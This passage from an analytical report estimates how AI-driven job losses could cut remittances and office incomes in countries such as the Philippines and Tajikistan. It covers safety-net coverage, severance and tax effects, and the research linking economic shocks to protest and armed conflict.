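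Sources disagree on the size of the fall. Russia's central bank reported that transfers to Tajikistan fell by two-thirds, from $3.83 billion in 2014 to $1.28 billion in 2015, according to Asia-Plus' *Amount of money transferred to Tajikistan from Russia reportedly falls 66.6 percent* (2016). Tajikistan's central bank reported a fall of one-third, according to an earlier Asia-Plus (2016) report. The Russian figure is hard to reconcile with *Russian Crisis Continues to Bite for Labour Migrants*, which gives a fall of 47% for the first three quarters of 2015. If transfers in 2014 came at an even pace, Tajikistan would have received about $1.5 billion in those nine months, more than the Russian central bank's total for the whole year. One-third is therefore the safer estimate, though the true fall may have been larger.

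The weaker ruble caused most of that fall. Migrants sent 3% more rubles than in 2014, but a ruble bought about 37% fewer dollars on average. Together these changes imply a fall of about 35% in dollars, close to what Tajikistan's central bank reported. Migrants also lost jobs, and the number of Tajiks going to Russia fell by 25%, according to Eurasianet. Russia had banned about 400,000 Tajiks from entering.

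With remittances at 42% of GDP, losing a third of them costs a country the equivalent of 14% of GDP. Yet the World Bank's *Economic Update Fall 2015* (2015) shows that Tajikistan's official economic growth barely slowed, from 6.7% in the first half of 2014 to 6.4% a year later. GDP counts what people produce inside a country, so it misses most of the damage when families can no longer afford imported flour or cooking oil. The World Food Program found that 55% of rural Tajik households relied mainly on remittances and that families spent 81% of this money on food. A government or investor watching only GDP and unemployment could easily miss such a shock.

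No mass protests followed. President Emomali Rahmon's government banned the main opposition party that year and stayed in power. A deputy defense minister led a brief armed mutiny in September 2015, but there is no good evidence that falling remittances caused it.

The 2009 recession was milder for most recipients. Remittances fell by about 5% across developing countries, and by roughly a tenth in Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador, where many families depended on relatives working in American construction. Tajikistan's central bank said that remittances to the country never fell by more than 15% in that crisis, according to The Moscow Times (2015), but World Bank data show a fall of around 30% in 2009. In both crises, migrants in jobs that a computer couldn't do lost income because the host country's economy shrank. AI could do the same to them if it caused or deepened a recession there.

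A weak currency can recover, though, and builders return to work when construction does. Jobs that AI takes over may never come back.

### How much the comparison countries could lose

The table shows how much a 10% fall in remittances would cost, as a share of GDP, in each of the six comparison countries that receive significant remittances. The cost is the percentage fall multiplied by remittances' share of GDP. These shares are approximate, except Tajikistan's.

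| Country | Remittances (share of GDP) | Cost of a 10% fall (share of GDP) | Typical work abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 48% | 4.8% | Construction, transport and trade in Russia |
| Jamaica | 18% | 1.8% | Care, hotels and other services in the US, Britain and Canada |
| Pakistan | 9% | 0.9% | Construction and driving in the Gulf |
| Philippines | 9% | 0.9% | Nursing, shipping and domestic work in many countries |
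| Kenya | 4% | 0.4% | Health care and other services, mostly in rich countries |
| India | 3–4% | 0.3–0.4% | Software in the US, construction in the Gulf |

Indian software engineers in the United States are the clearest case of migrants with highly exposed jobs, but India's economy depends little on the money they send home. Murugan and colleagues have no exposure score for Saudi Arabia, the largest source of Pakistan's remittances, so their method provides little information about Pakistan.

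Remittances may limit the harm that AI job losses do to the Philippines. They bring in about as much money as outsourced services do, and most of them come from nurses, sailors and domestic workers, whom AI can't easily replace. If call centers closed, many families would still receive money from a relative abroad, and some of the laid-off agents could go abroad themselves. A deep American recession could reduce income from remittances and outsourcing at the same time.

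### Do remittances calm people or pay for protest?

Political scientists disagree about whether remittances make unrest less likely. Regan and Frank (2014) argue in *Migrant remittances and the onset of civil war* that they do. In their account, governments use welfare payments to keep the peace, and when an economic crisis leaves a government unable to pay, money from abroad helps families get by. If Regan and Frank are right, a fall in remittances is most dangerous when the government is also short of money.

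Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright (2018), in *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Using data on protests against governments in 102 countries from 1976 to 2010, they found that remittances made protest more likely in autocracies but not in democracies. In eight African autocracies in 2008, they found that people who received remittances were more likely to protest in areas that supported the opposition, but not elsewhere. Extra money apparently helps people act on a grievance they already have, for example by paying for transport or a day off work. The same researchers argued in *Remittances and democratization* (2015) that remittances also make voters less dependent on the handouts that ruling parties use to keep their support.

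The difference between autocracies and democracies in how remittances affect protest may not be reliable. Blackwell's *On Model Dependence in the Estimation of Interactive Effects* shows that estimates of such differences can depend heavily on modeling choices, and uses remittances and protest as one of its two test cases.

Remittances can also pay for war. *Feeding the Tigers* (Bonadio, Levchenko and colleagues, 2026) examines the last 13 years of Sri Lanka's civil war, when the Tamil Tigers taxed Tamils abroad, often under threat. There are no records of how much money reached each district, so the study estimated it from districts' Facebook connections to countries where outgoing remittances rose or fell. In its model of the war, the Tigers would have lost half their territory if all remittances to Sri Lanka had been halved, and the government would have won in 1996 instead of 2009 without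 money from the four countries whose remittances most favored the Tigers. The exact dates are unreliable because Facebook didn't exist for the first eight years of the period. Still, the study gives good reason to think that a fall in remittances could sometimes make conflict less likely, because the Tigers depended on the money more than the government did.

Most of this research covers increases in remittances, whereas AI would reduce them. The closest test of a fall is *When the Money Stops* (Tertytchnaya, De Vries and colleagues, 2018), which used surveys that followed the same people in Kyrgyzstan from 2010 to 2013 and surveys from 28 countries in eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. When remittances fell, recipients became less satisfied with their finances and with their own government, even though the cause lay abroad.

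In a 2020 correction, Tertytchnaya and colleagues reported that they had matched some Kyrgyz respondents wrongly between surveys. The main result held after the correction, but one of their measures of remittances was no longer statistically significant. A later attempt to reproduce the study from its data and code confirmed both main claims it checked but not two lesser ones, according to FORRT's *When the Money Stops*. The finding is fairly well supported, but it concerns trust in leaders, which can fall considerably before people protest.

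In a democracy such as Jamaica or the Philippines, people who blame the government for lost remittances can vote against it, so the most likely result is an electoral upset. People in Tajikistan don't have that option, and although a fall in remittances angers them, it also leaves the government's opponents with less money. This may help explain why there was so little unrest there in 2015.

Preotu (2016), in *Emigration as a Pacifying Force*, found that emigration to rich countries reduced conflict in the developing countries people left. If jobs abroad disappeared, Tajikistan would have to find work for hundreds of thousands of returning young men while their families had less money to support them.

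## What cushions people who lose their jobs

A laid-off call-center agent, or a migrant who comes home without work, may be able to draw on state benefits, severance pay, relatives, a job abroad or casual work. In most of the comparison countries, the state provides little of this help.

### From a legal right to money in the bank

The value of unemployment benefits depends on how many workers have a legal right to them, how many receive them, what share of the earlier wage they replace, how long they last and how quickly they start.

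Nearly half of the world's workers have a legal right to unemployment benefits, but only 16.7% of unemployed people receive them, according to the ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* (2024). The share receiving them is 56.1% in high-income countries, 2.5% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.2% in low-income ones. Many go without because they worked informally, had the wrong kind of contract or hadn't paid in for long enough. Others have used up their benefits or never had a job.

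The table gives the ILO's latest figures for the comparison countries, with the year of the data in brackets. The last column is about poverty relief for people the ILO counts as vulnerable, which means all children, plus most adults who are outside contributory social insurance.

| Country | Unemployed people who receive cash benefits | Vulnerable people who receive poverty relief |
|---|---|---|
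| Germany | 100% (2022) | 100% (2022) |
| United States | 50.5% (2021) | 87.6% (2023) |
| China | 21.9% (2021) | 38.7% (2021) |
| South Africa | 14.1% (2020) | 54.6% (2022) |
| Tajikistan | 6.5% (2021) | 13.8% (2021) |
| Philippines | 5.6% (2021) | 22.7% (2022) |
| India | 0% (2022) | 38.2% (2022) |
| Pakistan | 0% (2022) | 17.1% (2022) |
| Jamaica | 0% (2022) | 14.1% (2022) |
| Kenya | 0% (2022) | 3.6% (2021) |

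The American figure is higher than it would be in normal times because it includes emergency pandemic programs. In 2015, the figure for North America, where most of the unemployed live in the United States, was 29.6%. Germany reaches 100% partly because people without insurance can claim tax-funded basic support.

Poverty relief would do little for most displaced office workers. The main Philippine cash program supports poor households with children and finds them through a survey, so a family that was living on a call-center wage last month won't be on the list. South Africa pays a grant to adults with almost no income, but only about 370 rand ($20) a month. A Kenyan who labels data for an online platform may be in what the ILO calls the "missing middle", people who are neither poor enough for relief nor registered for social insurance.

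### Four displaced office workers

Suppose four women have each worked in an office for five years and lose their jobs to AI on the same day, in Germany, the United States, the Philippines and India. The share of a year's wages that each can expect from unemployment benefits is:

S = L × A × R × D / 12

L is the chance that the law covers a worker who loses her job, A is the chance that she receives the benefit if she is covered, R is the benefit's replacement rate, and D is the number of months the benefit lasts, capped at 12.

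All the inputs below are assumptions. The replacement rates and durations roughly follow each country's rules, but the chances and waiting times are guesses. The zero for India is based on the ILO's figure.

| | Germany | United States | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage (L) | 100% | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Actual coverage if the law covers her (A) | 95% | 75% | 60% | – |
| Replacement rate (R) | 60% | 40% | 50% | – |
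| Duration in months (D) | 12 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Wait for money in months | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | – |
| Share of a year's wages replaced (S) | 57% | 14% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Share of the first three months' wages received by then | 38% | 21% | 18% | 0% |

The Philippine worker's chance of receiving a benefit is much better than the ILO's 5.6% because she had a formal job, paid contributions and only recently became unemployed. The calculation also leaves out the ceiling on insured pay, which would reduce her benefit if she earned more than that.

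After three months, the Philippine benefit looks nearly as good as the American one because the Philippines pays its full two months of benefits at once, but it pays nothing after that. If the Philippines paid for six months, the benefit would replace 13.5% of a year's wages, almost as much as in the United States. Raising actual coverage to 100% would bring that share to only 7.5%, so the short duration is the bigger weakness.

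These figures are averages. In the Philippine case, 54% of displaced workers would receive a month's pay and 46% would receive nothing.

The result also depends on how the employer ends the job. An agent on floating status probably couldn't claim until the company dismissed her, so she would have received nothing in the first three months.

Her younger sister, who never got hired, would get no insurance benefit in any of the four countries. In Germany she might qualify for basic support, depending on her household's means. A few governments have tried to fill this gap. According to the ILO, Algeria introduced a benefit in 2024 for young first-time jobseekers with low incomes.

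Governments can sometimes pay people who have no regular entitlement to benefits. Emergency programs reached 1.7 billion people in developing countries during the pandemic, and countries that already had good delivery systems responded better, according to a summary of the World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025* (2025). Outsourcing workers who lose their jobs should be easier to pay than street vendors because they have bank accounts and appear in payroll records. But the government would have to decide to help them when many poorer people get nothing.

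### Severance pay, relatives and jobs abroad

In 80 countries, severance pay is the only protection the law gives people who lose their jobs. In countries that also have unemployment benefits, severance can be worth more. Philippine law requires an employer that replaces workers with labor-saving devices to pay them at least one month's wages for each year of service. After five years, a worker could claim five months' pay in severance, compared with one month's pay from unemployment insurance.

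If the employer says it cut her job to prevent losses, the minimum falls to half a month's pay for each year worked. If she resigns, she usually gets nothing. The same agent could receive five months' pay, two and a half months' pay or nothing, so her employer has a financial reason not to mention AI. The distinction also matters in the dispute over resignations at TCS, because Indian law generally requires severance pay for a layoff but not for a resignation.

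Severance pay helps young workers least, because they haven't worked for long. It also has to come from an employer that may have just lost its only client. If a foreign outsourcing company closes its local subsidiary, former staff may win a claim for severance and still struggle to collect the money.

Relatives can help quickly and without paperwork. But a call-center agent is often the one who supports the rest of the family, for example by paying her brother's college fees. If she loses her job, the family loses its main source of help when it most needs it. Family support also works badly when many people in the same town lose their jobs at once, unless some relatives work abroad or in a different industry.

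Emigration helps people whose skills other countries need. A Filipino nurse can find work in Britain or Germany, but AI that replaces an insurance clerk in Manila can also do her job in London. She could retrain as a caregiver, but that takes time and money. Migrants also have less protection if they lose a job abroad, because many countries exclude foreigners from unemployment benefits or don't let them carry contributions across borders.

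### How informal work hides job losses

Many displaced workers in poor countries would drive motorcycle taxis, sell food or take odd jobs online, so they wouldn't count as unemployed. The ILO estimates that 435 million people worldwide wanted a job but didn't have one in 2023, more than twice the number counted as unemployed.

Suppose 100,000 call-center agents lose their jobs. Within a few months, 70,000 find informal work at 40% of their old pay, and 30,000 stay unemployed. The official count of unemployed people rises by 30,000, so it misses 70% of the displaced workers. Yet the group has lost 72% of its wages:

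(70,000 × 0.6 + 30,000 × 1) / 100,000 = 0.72

When laid-off office workers become motorcycle taxi drivers, the number of passengers doesn't rise to match, so existing drivers earn less too. No estimate of AI exposure includes these existing drivers, who never worked in an office.

Informal work keeps people fed, but it makes the next shock worse, because informal workers usually stop paying into social insurance. It can also make the job market look healthier than it is. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports from another ILO study that global unemployment should stay at about 4.9% in 2026, while progress toward decent work has stalled.

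### Can governments afford to do more?

Job losses reduce a government's revenue while increasing its costs. In an opinion article for the news agency Inter Press Service, Isabel Ortiz and Bill Shoulder warn that AI could drain the tax revenue that pays for hospitals, schools and pensions. This danger is greatest where the state depends heavily on taxing wages, as some of the countries with the best safety nets do.

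A German worker who costs her employer €5,000 a month takes home about €2,600. The other €2,400 goes to taxes and social contributions. If she loses her job, the state loses that €2,400 and pays her about €1,560 in benefits, which leaves the public finances almost €4,000 a month worse off.

The state can recover some of this from her employer. If the AI that replaced her costs €1,000 a month, the company's profit rises by €4,000, and a 30% profit tax brings in €1,200. That leaves a gap of about €2,800 a month, or €33 billion a year for a million displaced workers, which is a little under 1% of GDP. Germany could easily borrow that much, but borrowing would be harder if the losses were permanent and kept growing.

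The Philippine state would lose less per worker. If the country lost 30% of its outsourced services, as in the earlier scenario, the state would lose about 9,500 pesos a month in taxes and social contributions for each displaced agent, or 27% of the agent's wage. But the foreign clients would keep the savings from AI, so the Philippines would have no extra profit to tax.

Even so, the Philippines could probably afford a much better benefit for a limited time. Paying all 570,000 displaced workers 60% of their wages for a year would cost 144 billion pesos ($2.3 billion), which is about 0.5% of GDP, or roughly 3% of the national government's revenue. The larger obstacles are that the country has no program to pay it, and that farmers and vendors might reasonably ask why former office workers should receive so much more than they do.

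Debt leaves some other governments much less able to support people who lose their jobs. In recent years, Pakistan's federal government has spent around half of its revenue on interest, and Kenya's government has spent about a third. Such governments may have to cut other spending to pay for new benefits. They also can't easily borrow in a crisis, because lenders demand higher interest just when export income is falling.

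*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* suggests taxing the returns to capital to share the gains from AI. It also describes AI investment as increasingly concentrated in a few companies and countries. This concentration makes such a tax far more useful to the United States than to Kenya, because a country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or other taxable presence there, and an AI company in California can sell to customers in Kenya without one.

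Poorer countries can tax local purchases of AI instead. The Philippines charges 12% value-added tax on foreign digital services. If a Manila bank paid $200 a month for an AI that replaced a clerk, the tax would bring in $24 a month, while social insurance would lose about $70 in contributions. When an American phone company replaces its Manila agents with AI, the purchase takes place outside the Philippines, so the Philippines collects no tax on it.

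Special taxes on foreign digital companies might raise more revenue, but they can provoke retaliation. India abolished its levy in 2025 while trying to avoid American tariffs. This is one reason UN DESA's *World Social Report 2026* (2026) calls for international cooperation on fair taxation.

### Does support prevent unrest?

The best long-run evidence comes from budget cuts. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) compared changes in government spending with unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in New York Times reports. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events in years when spending rose, 2.7 when the government cut it by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when the cuts reached 5%. Moderate cuts made no difference, and tax increases had only small effects.

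Bad times could cause both cuts and unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked at cuts that a country made after its neighbors had made them. The idea is that governments copy one another's policies, so this part of the change has less to do with conditions at home. They compared the effect of an additional cut of 2.5% of GDP under the two methods:

- The simple correlation gives 0.16 more events a year per 10 million people, against an average of 0.72.
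- The method based on neighbors' cuts gives 1.7 more events.

The second estimate is ten times the first. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would make the simple correlation too low. That may explain part of the gap, but neighbors' cuts predict a country's own cuts only moderately well, and neighboring countries often share the same crisis. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In the data after 1970, the effect also remained when they controlled for changes in unemployment, so job losses alone don't explain it.

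India's rural job guarantee, which offered rural households 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage, provides evidence on adding support rather than removing it. Before the program, violence rose after poor monsoon rains cut farm incomes, especially in areas with a Maoist insurgency. To test whether the program reduced conflict, Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, compared how violence responded to poor rains with and without it. This was possible because the government introduced the program in different districts at different times.

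The program broke the link between bad harvests and conflict, and violence stayed lower. An earlier version of the paper, *Can workfare programs moderate violence?* (Fetzer, 2014), also concluded that insurgent violence no longer depended on income. This evidence is stronger than the European study's because the bad harvests were caused by weather, which people can't choose. However, districts that received the program early were poorer and may have differed in other ways.

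But Paldam (1993), whom Ponticelli and Voth cite, found that unrest in South America in the 1980s rose before governments introduced austerity and fell once they carried it out. People may protest most while they still hope to stop a decision. Most of the French strikes in 1995 came right after the prime minister announced cuts, which fits this pattern. Ponticelli and Voth also cite work by Alesina and colleagues, who found that governments usually don't lose votes after austerity, so a policy that causes riots won't necessarily hurt a government in the next election.

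Money can also help people protest, as Escribà-Folch and colleagues found with remittances in autocracies. Unemployment benefits might do the same by giving angry graduates time to organize, though this is speculation.

### From farm workers to office workers

The Indian result probably has little relevance to a software engineer in Bengaluru. At about 300 rupees a day, 100 days of guaranteed work pays about 30,000 rupees. A farm laborer who normally finds 200 days of work a year at the same wage would earn 50% more. An engineer who had earned 60,000 rupees a month would get two weeks' pay for 100 days of manual labor, and she wouldn't qualify if she lived in a city.

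The length of the shock matters too. After a bad monsoon, temporary work can support a family until the next harvest, but jobs that AI takes over may never return, and no government can pay a full wage forever. German-style subsidies for reduced working hours also suit temporary losses, because they keep workers attached to an employer that is expected to need them again.

The political response also differs. Fetzer studied an armed insurgency that recruited in poor rural areas, whereas office workers who lose their jobs are more likely to march, strike or vote for an outsider. They also lose a career and its status, which benefits can't restore, so income support may do less to calm them even when it replaces the same share of their income.

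The European study is closer because it covers demonstrations and strikes in urban economies, but it is about people losing public services and benefits they already had. India has almost no unemployment benefits to cut. The effect also appeared only in democracies, so the study offers little evidence about China or Tajikistan. It seems most relevant to a country such as Germany, if its government responded to falling wage-tax revenue with large cuts. In the Philippine scenario, the lost taxes and social contributions are about 0.2% of GDP, far too little to force cuts on the scale associated with more unrest in Europe.

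The finding that tax increases have little effect on unrest may not hold elsewhere either. Kenya's 2024 protests began over a tax bill, and many Kenyans had little government assistance to lose.

Unemployment benefit coverage alone is a poor guide to where educated young people will revolt. In Nepal in 2025, tens of thousands of young people protested over unemployment and other grievances, and the prime minister resigned, according to Global Issues' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026). The ILO lists coverage as 0% in Nepal, Bangladesh and Kenya, but also in Botswana and Singapore, which are among the calmest countries in their regions. France has 100% coverage and had mass protests over pensions in 2023.

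## When economic shocks lead to unrest

Nepal's government fell in 2025 and Botswana's didn't, and unemployment benefits can't explain the difference. Researchers have four main explanations for why hardship leads to revolt in some places but not others, and they disagree about which AI job losses would be most dangerous.

### Four explanations and what they predict

People may fight because they have little to lose. A farm laborer who joins a rebel group gives up his wages, which economists call the opportunity cost of joining. When wages fall, he gives up less. On this view, AI is most dangerous where it cuts the incomes of people who are already poor, such as motorcycle taxi drivers who earn less once laid-off clerks start driving too.

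People may also fight because larger profits or tax revenues make a mine, a territory or the government itself more worth seizing. In this case, the danger comes from the wealth AI creates, and it is greatest where that wealth is poorly defended.

Disappointment may contribute more to unrest than poverty does. The sociologist James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions tend to come when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal. By that reasoning, a call-center agent who can no longer put her brother through college as she had expected might be more likely to revolt than a farm laborer who earns even less.

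Grievances may be too common to explain much about when unrest occurs. Protesters also need a way to find one another and act together, and they rarely bring down a government whose police, army and leading politicians stay united. In her 1979 study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, Theda Skocpol attributed them in large part to the breakdown of the state. If this is right, two countries could lose the same share of jobs to AI and have very different political outcomes.

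More than one of these explanations can be true, but they sometimes predict opposite outcomes. If AI job losses reduce a government's revenue, there is less to gain from seizing the state, but the government also has less money to pay soldiers and buy off opponents. *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi 2014) lists both effects among the mechanisms that researchers have trouble telling apart.

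### How AI could lower wages and raise the prize

In *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008) combine wages and the prize from seizing wealth in a single model. The model economy has one industry that relies mostly on capital, such as machines, and another that relies mostly on labor. Some people work in neither and live by taking what others produce. Dal Bó and Dal Bó call this appropriation, which ranges from stealing car stereos to running a guerrilla army that taxes a territory.

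People choose whichever activity pays more, so in the end both must pay the same:

[A(x) / x] · [rK + w(L − x)] = [1 − A(x)] · w

Here x is the number of people who live by appropriation, A(x) is the share of output they take, K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, r is the return on a unit of capital, and w is the wage. The left side is what each appropriator gets. The right side is what a worker keeps of her wage after the appropriators have taken their share. The equation simplifies to:

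A(x) / x = w / (rK + wL)

If wages fall relative to the return on capital, the right side shrinks, so the left side must shrink too. It does so when more people take up appropriation, because each of them then gets a smaller share.

When new technology makes the capital-intensive industry expand, that industry draws machines and workers away from the labor-intensive one. The labor-intensive industry releases more workers per machine than the growing industry needs, so wages fall and the return on capital rises. This can happen even if the technology isn't labor-saving, although Dal Bó and Dal Bó note that labor-saving technology would produce the result more easily.

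Suppose there are 100 workers and 100 units of capital, each earning 1, and x appropriators together take x / (195 + x) of what the others produce. Five people then become appropriators and take 2.5% of output. If AI lowers wages by 5% and raises the return on capital by 5%, the number of appropriators rises to about 16, and they take 7.4%. The size of the increase depends on the formula, which is invented for this example, but the model predicts an increase for any formula in which each additional appropriator adds less to the total taken.

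In one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples, a 5% productivity gain in the capital-intensive industry makes the economy richer, but larger gains make it poorer because too many people stop producing. Eventually even the owners of capital lose. In a version of the model where capital can't move between industries, conflict can grow even while wages rise, as long as the wealth worth taking rises faster than wages.

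In the model, wage subsidies reduce appropriation because they make work pay better, but payments that people get whether or not they work don't reduce it. India's rural job guarantee, which reduced violence, paid people for working. The model leaves out anger and hunger, though, so it's a poor reason to deny unconditional payments to displaced office workers.

The prize from AI matters in this model only if someone can seize it. Rebels can seize an oil field but not the profits of an AI company in California. When an American phone company replaces its Manila agents with AI, it keeps the savings, so the Philippines has poorer workers but no larger prize. The United States has the larger prize, but its courts and police protect property well, so Americans who want a share are more likely to vote for a tax than to take it by force. Falling wages and a larger prize would be most dangerous in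 a country where property rights are weak and local banks, landlords or officials get the gains from AI.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

The best-known test of these ideas comes from Colombia's civil war. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) compared more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee needs a lot of labor and oil needs little, so a rise in the price of coffee mainly raises wages, while a rise in the price of oil mainly raises the amount of money worth stealing. World prices move largely independently of fighting in any one Colombian town, so Dube and Vargas could check whether violence changed more, when prices moved, in places that produced a lot of either commodity.

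The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In Colombia, this led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more war deaths in municipalities that grew coffee than in those that didn't. Wages and working hours also fell more in the coffee-growing municipalities. With oil, violence rose when the price rose. The oil price increased by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 14% in oil-producing areas, where local governments had more revenue and armed groups kidnapped more politicians.

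The violence doesn't seem to have come from ruined coffee farmers switching to coca, which armed groups fight over. Dube and Vargas found no such shift in satellite data for the coffee areas. They also found the same contrast between other crops, such as sugar and tobacco, and other natural resources, such as coal and gold.

The collapse of coffee prices in Colombia is a weak guide to how office workers would respond to automation. Both coffee price collapses and the automation of call-center work reduce the demand for labor in particular places, but a Colombian coffee picker who lost his income could join an armed group that was already recruiting nearby. The comparison between India's rural insurgency and office workers is also weak.

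The pattern holds reasonably well elsewhere. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, collected 46 natural experiments. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, but higher farm prices reduced it and higher oil prices increased it. The farm result is less certain than the oil result because it loses statistical significance (p = 0.165) in a method that allows the true effect to differ between places. One likely reason is that farms differ in how much labor they use. In the Philippines, for example, higher banana prices worsened conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit.

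### Do shocks start new conflicts?

Colombia's war was already decades old when the price of coffee collapsed. AI job losses would often hit countries at peace, so it matters more whether economic shocks can start a conflict than whether they can worsen one.

Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that economic shocks generally don't lead to unrest. They used the export prices of 65 commodities from 1957 to 2007 and looked separately at how conflicts start and how they continue. Price shocks had no effect on the start of new conflicts, even when large shocks hit high-risk countries. Higher prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. Bazzi reports the same result for undemocratic, poor, unequal and ethnically polarized countries. In an earlier version, also titled *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi (2011) found that price shocks had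 little effect on coups.

The 2011 version of *Economic Shocks and Conflict* suggests this may be because starting a war is harder than escalating one. Starting one requires leaders, weapons and secrecy, which a fall in wages does not provide.

Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, disputes the finding using the same data for 118 low- and middle-income countries. The disagreement is about how to combine many prices into one index. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each commodity by its share of the country's recent exports, so the weights changed over time. If unrest disrupts the coffee harvest in a country that exports coffee and cocoa, coffee's share of exports falls and the index moves, even if world prices don't. Ciccone kept the weights fixed to avoid this problem, and found that a typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) made a civil war about 30%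 less likely to start.

Ciccone's argument for fixed weights is convincing, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because Bazzi reports that fixing the weights at their 1980 values made no difference. The two analyses also differ in other ways, including how they group commodities and whether they account for the size of exports relative to the economy. In any case, a relative increase of 30% adds little when the initial risk is small. If a country normally had a 2% chance of civil war in a given year, such a fall in farm prices would raise it to about 2.6%.

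*Macroeconomic Shocks and Conflict* (Leepipatpiboon, Castrovillari and Mineyama, 2023) comes closer to measuring a loss of national income. It covers 133 low- and middle-income countries and counts every use of armed force by an organized group that killed at least one person. When changes in world commodity prices cost a country 1% of GDP, it had 0.05 more of these events per million people, an increase of 1.6% over the average. The effect lasted at least two years. It was twice as large in low-income countries, and larger where inequality was high or the government was short of money.

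In the earlier scenario where the Philippines loses 30% of its outsourced services, the direct loss of income is 1.6% of GDP. If lost outsourcing income had the same effect as lost commodity income, the country could expect about nine more violent events a year among its 115 million people, which is nowhere near a breakdown. The estimate is rough, because Leepipatpiboon and colleagues also used weights that change over time. They left out protests and riots, which are the more likely response from office workers.

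### How the IMF counts unrest

Researchers have no agreed way to count protests. *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2020) describes the IMF's Reported Social Unrest Index, which counts the news articles that match search terms for unrest each month in 130 countries. When coverage of a country suddenly jumps, the index records an unrest event. For example, if a country that normally appears in 20 such articles a month appears in 200, something has probably happened there.

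Barrett and colleagues compared these spikes with independent timelines of four regional waves of unrest and found a very close match. The index is also available with almost no delay, which would be useful if AI job losses came quickly.

However, the index has weaknesses because it measures journalists' attention, which varies by country. A country whose government keeps reporters out may seem calmer than it is. A week of peaceful marches and the burning of a parliament can each count as one event. The assembly of about 100 outsourcing workers in Manila would almost certainly not count at all, so the index will miss the early stages of a movement.

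In the six months after an unrest event, further unrest is 3 percentage points more frequent in the same country, with a smaller increase in neighboring countries. But Barrett and colleagues found that recent unrest predicts future unrest no better than a country's long-run average does. Some countries have frequent protests and others rarely do, and knowing that a country had a riot last month adds little to a forecast based on that history.

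Unrest can also make an economic shock worse. Using an index of unrest, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Social Unrest* (Hadzi-Vaskov, Pienknagura and Ricci, 2021) found that GDP was about 1 percentage point lower six quarters after an unrest event. The damage was greater when protests were about social and economic problems than when they were about politics or elections. Strong institutions, and a government with room to spend or cut interest rates, limited the damage. Services were hit hard. Riots in Manila could push foreign clients of its outsourcing firms toward AI, as a work stoppage could.

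### Predicting unrest a year ahead

In *Forecasting Social Unrest*, Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021) trained a machine-learning model on more than 340 indicators for 125 countries from 1996 to 2020. The model correctly forecast unrest in the following year about two-thirds of the time.

Even with two-thirds accuracy, most of the model's warnings would be false, because unrest is uncommon. Suppose 12 of the 125 countries will have unrest next year, and the model is right about two-thirds of those countries and two-thirds of the calm ones. It would correctly flag 8 countries and wrongly flag about 38. A flagged country would have a 17% chance of unrest, compared with about 10% for a country picked at random. Always predicting calm would be right 90% of the time, but would miss all 12 countries that had unrest.

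The most important predictors were high levels of past unrest, food price inflation and mobile phone use. These fit the explanations based on hardship and organization fairly well, but predictors aren't necessarily causes. Phones help people organize, but they may also be more common in countries that have unrest for other reasons.

Redl and Hlatshwayo don't name unemployment among the main predictors of unrest. A loss of outsourcing income could still contribute to unrest by weakening the peso and raising food prices, which would give the many people who had never worked in an office a reason to protest. The model's data end in 2020, so it can't reflect job losses from generative AI.

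### Educated people without suitable work

Most of the evidence so far concerns farm workers and armed groups. AI threatens the office jobs that students expect to get, so research on educated people with poor prospects is more relevant.

Filipe Campante and Davin Chor studied how schooling and job prospects related to the Arab uprisings of 2010–11. In Tunisia and Egypt, average years of schooling had more than doubled since 1980, but good jobs had not kept pace. Using surveys from many countries, Campante and Chor estimated what each person would normally earn given their schooling and other characteristics, and compared that with their actual earnings. People who earned less than expected were more likely to join demonstrations and strikes. Across countries, governments were also more likely to lose power when schooling had risen but the economy was weak.

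Campante and Chor's explanation is closer to opportunity cost than to disappointment. Education gives people skills they can use in a job or in politics, such as writing, arguing and organizing. When jobs pay badly, a graduate gives up less income by spending her time on politics. It is hard to tell from the surveys whether graduates act for this reason or out of anger, and the difference may not matter much to a government.

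Rapid job losses from AI could quickly widen the gap between what workers expect to earn and what they actually earn. For example, a Filipino graduate might earn 35,000 pesos a month in a call center, a normal wage for someone with her education. If she lost that job and became a motorcycle taxi driver at 40% of the pay, she might still earn more than a farm laborer who has never protested, but she would earn 21,000 pesos a month less than is normal for her education.

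In Tunisia, Bangladesh and Nepal, young people with poor prospects helped bring down governments. Jobs played a different part in each case.

**Tunisia, 2010–11.** In December 2010 a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after an official confiscated his scales. He had never been to university, but many early reports called him an unemployed graduate. The mistake spread easily because about 23% of Tunisian graduates were unemployed, compared with 13% of the labor force. The first protests, in poor inland towns, were largely about jobs. Then police killed protesters, and people in richer cities joined in, angry about repression and the corruption of the president's family. On January 10, President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali promised 300,000 new jobs. He fled four days later, after the army failed to rescue him.

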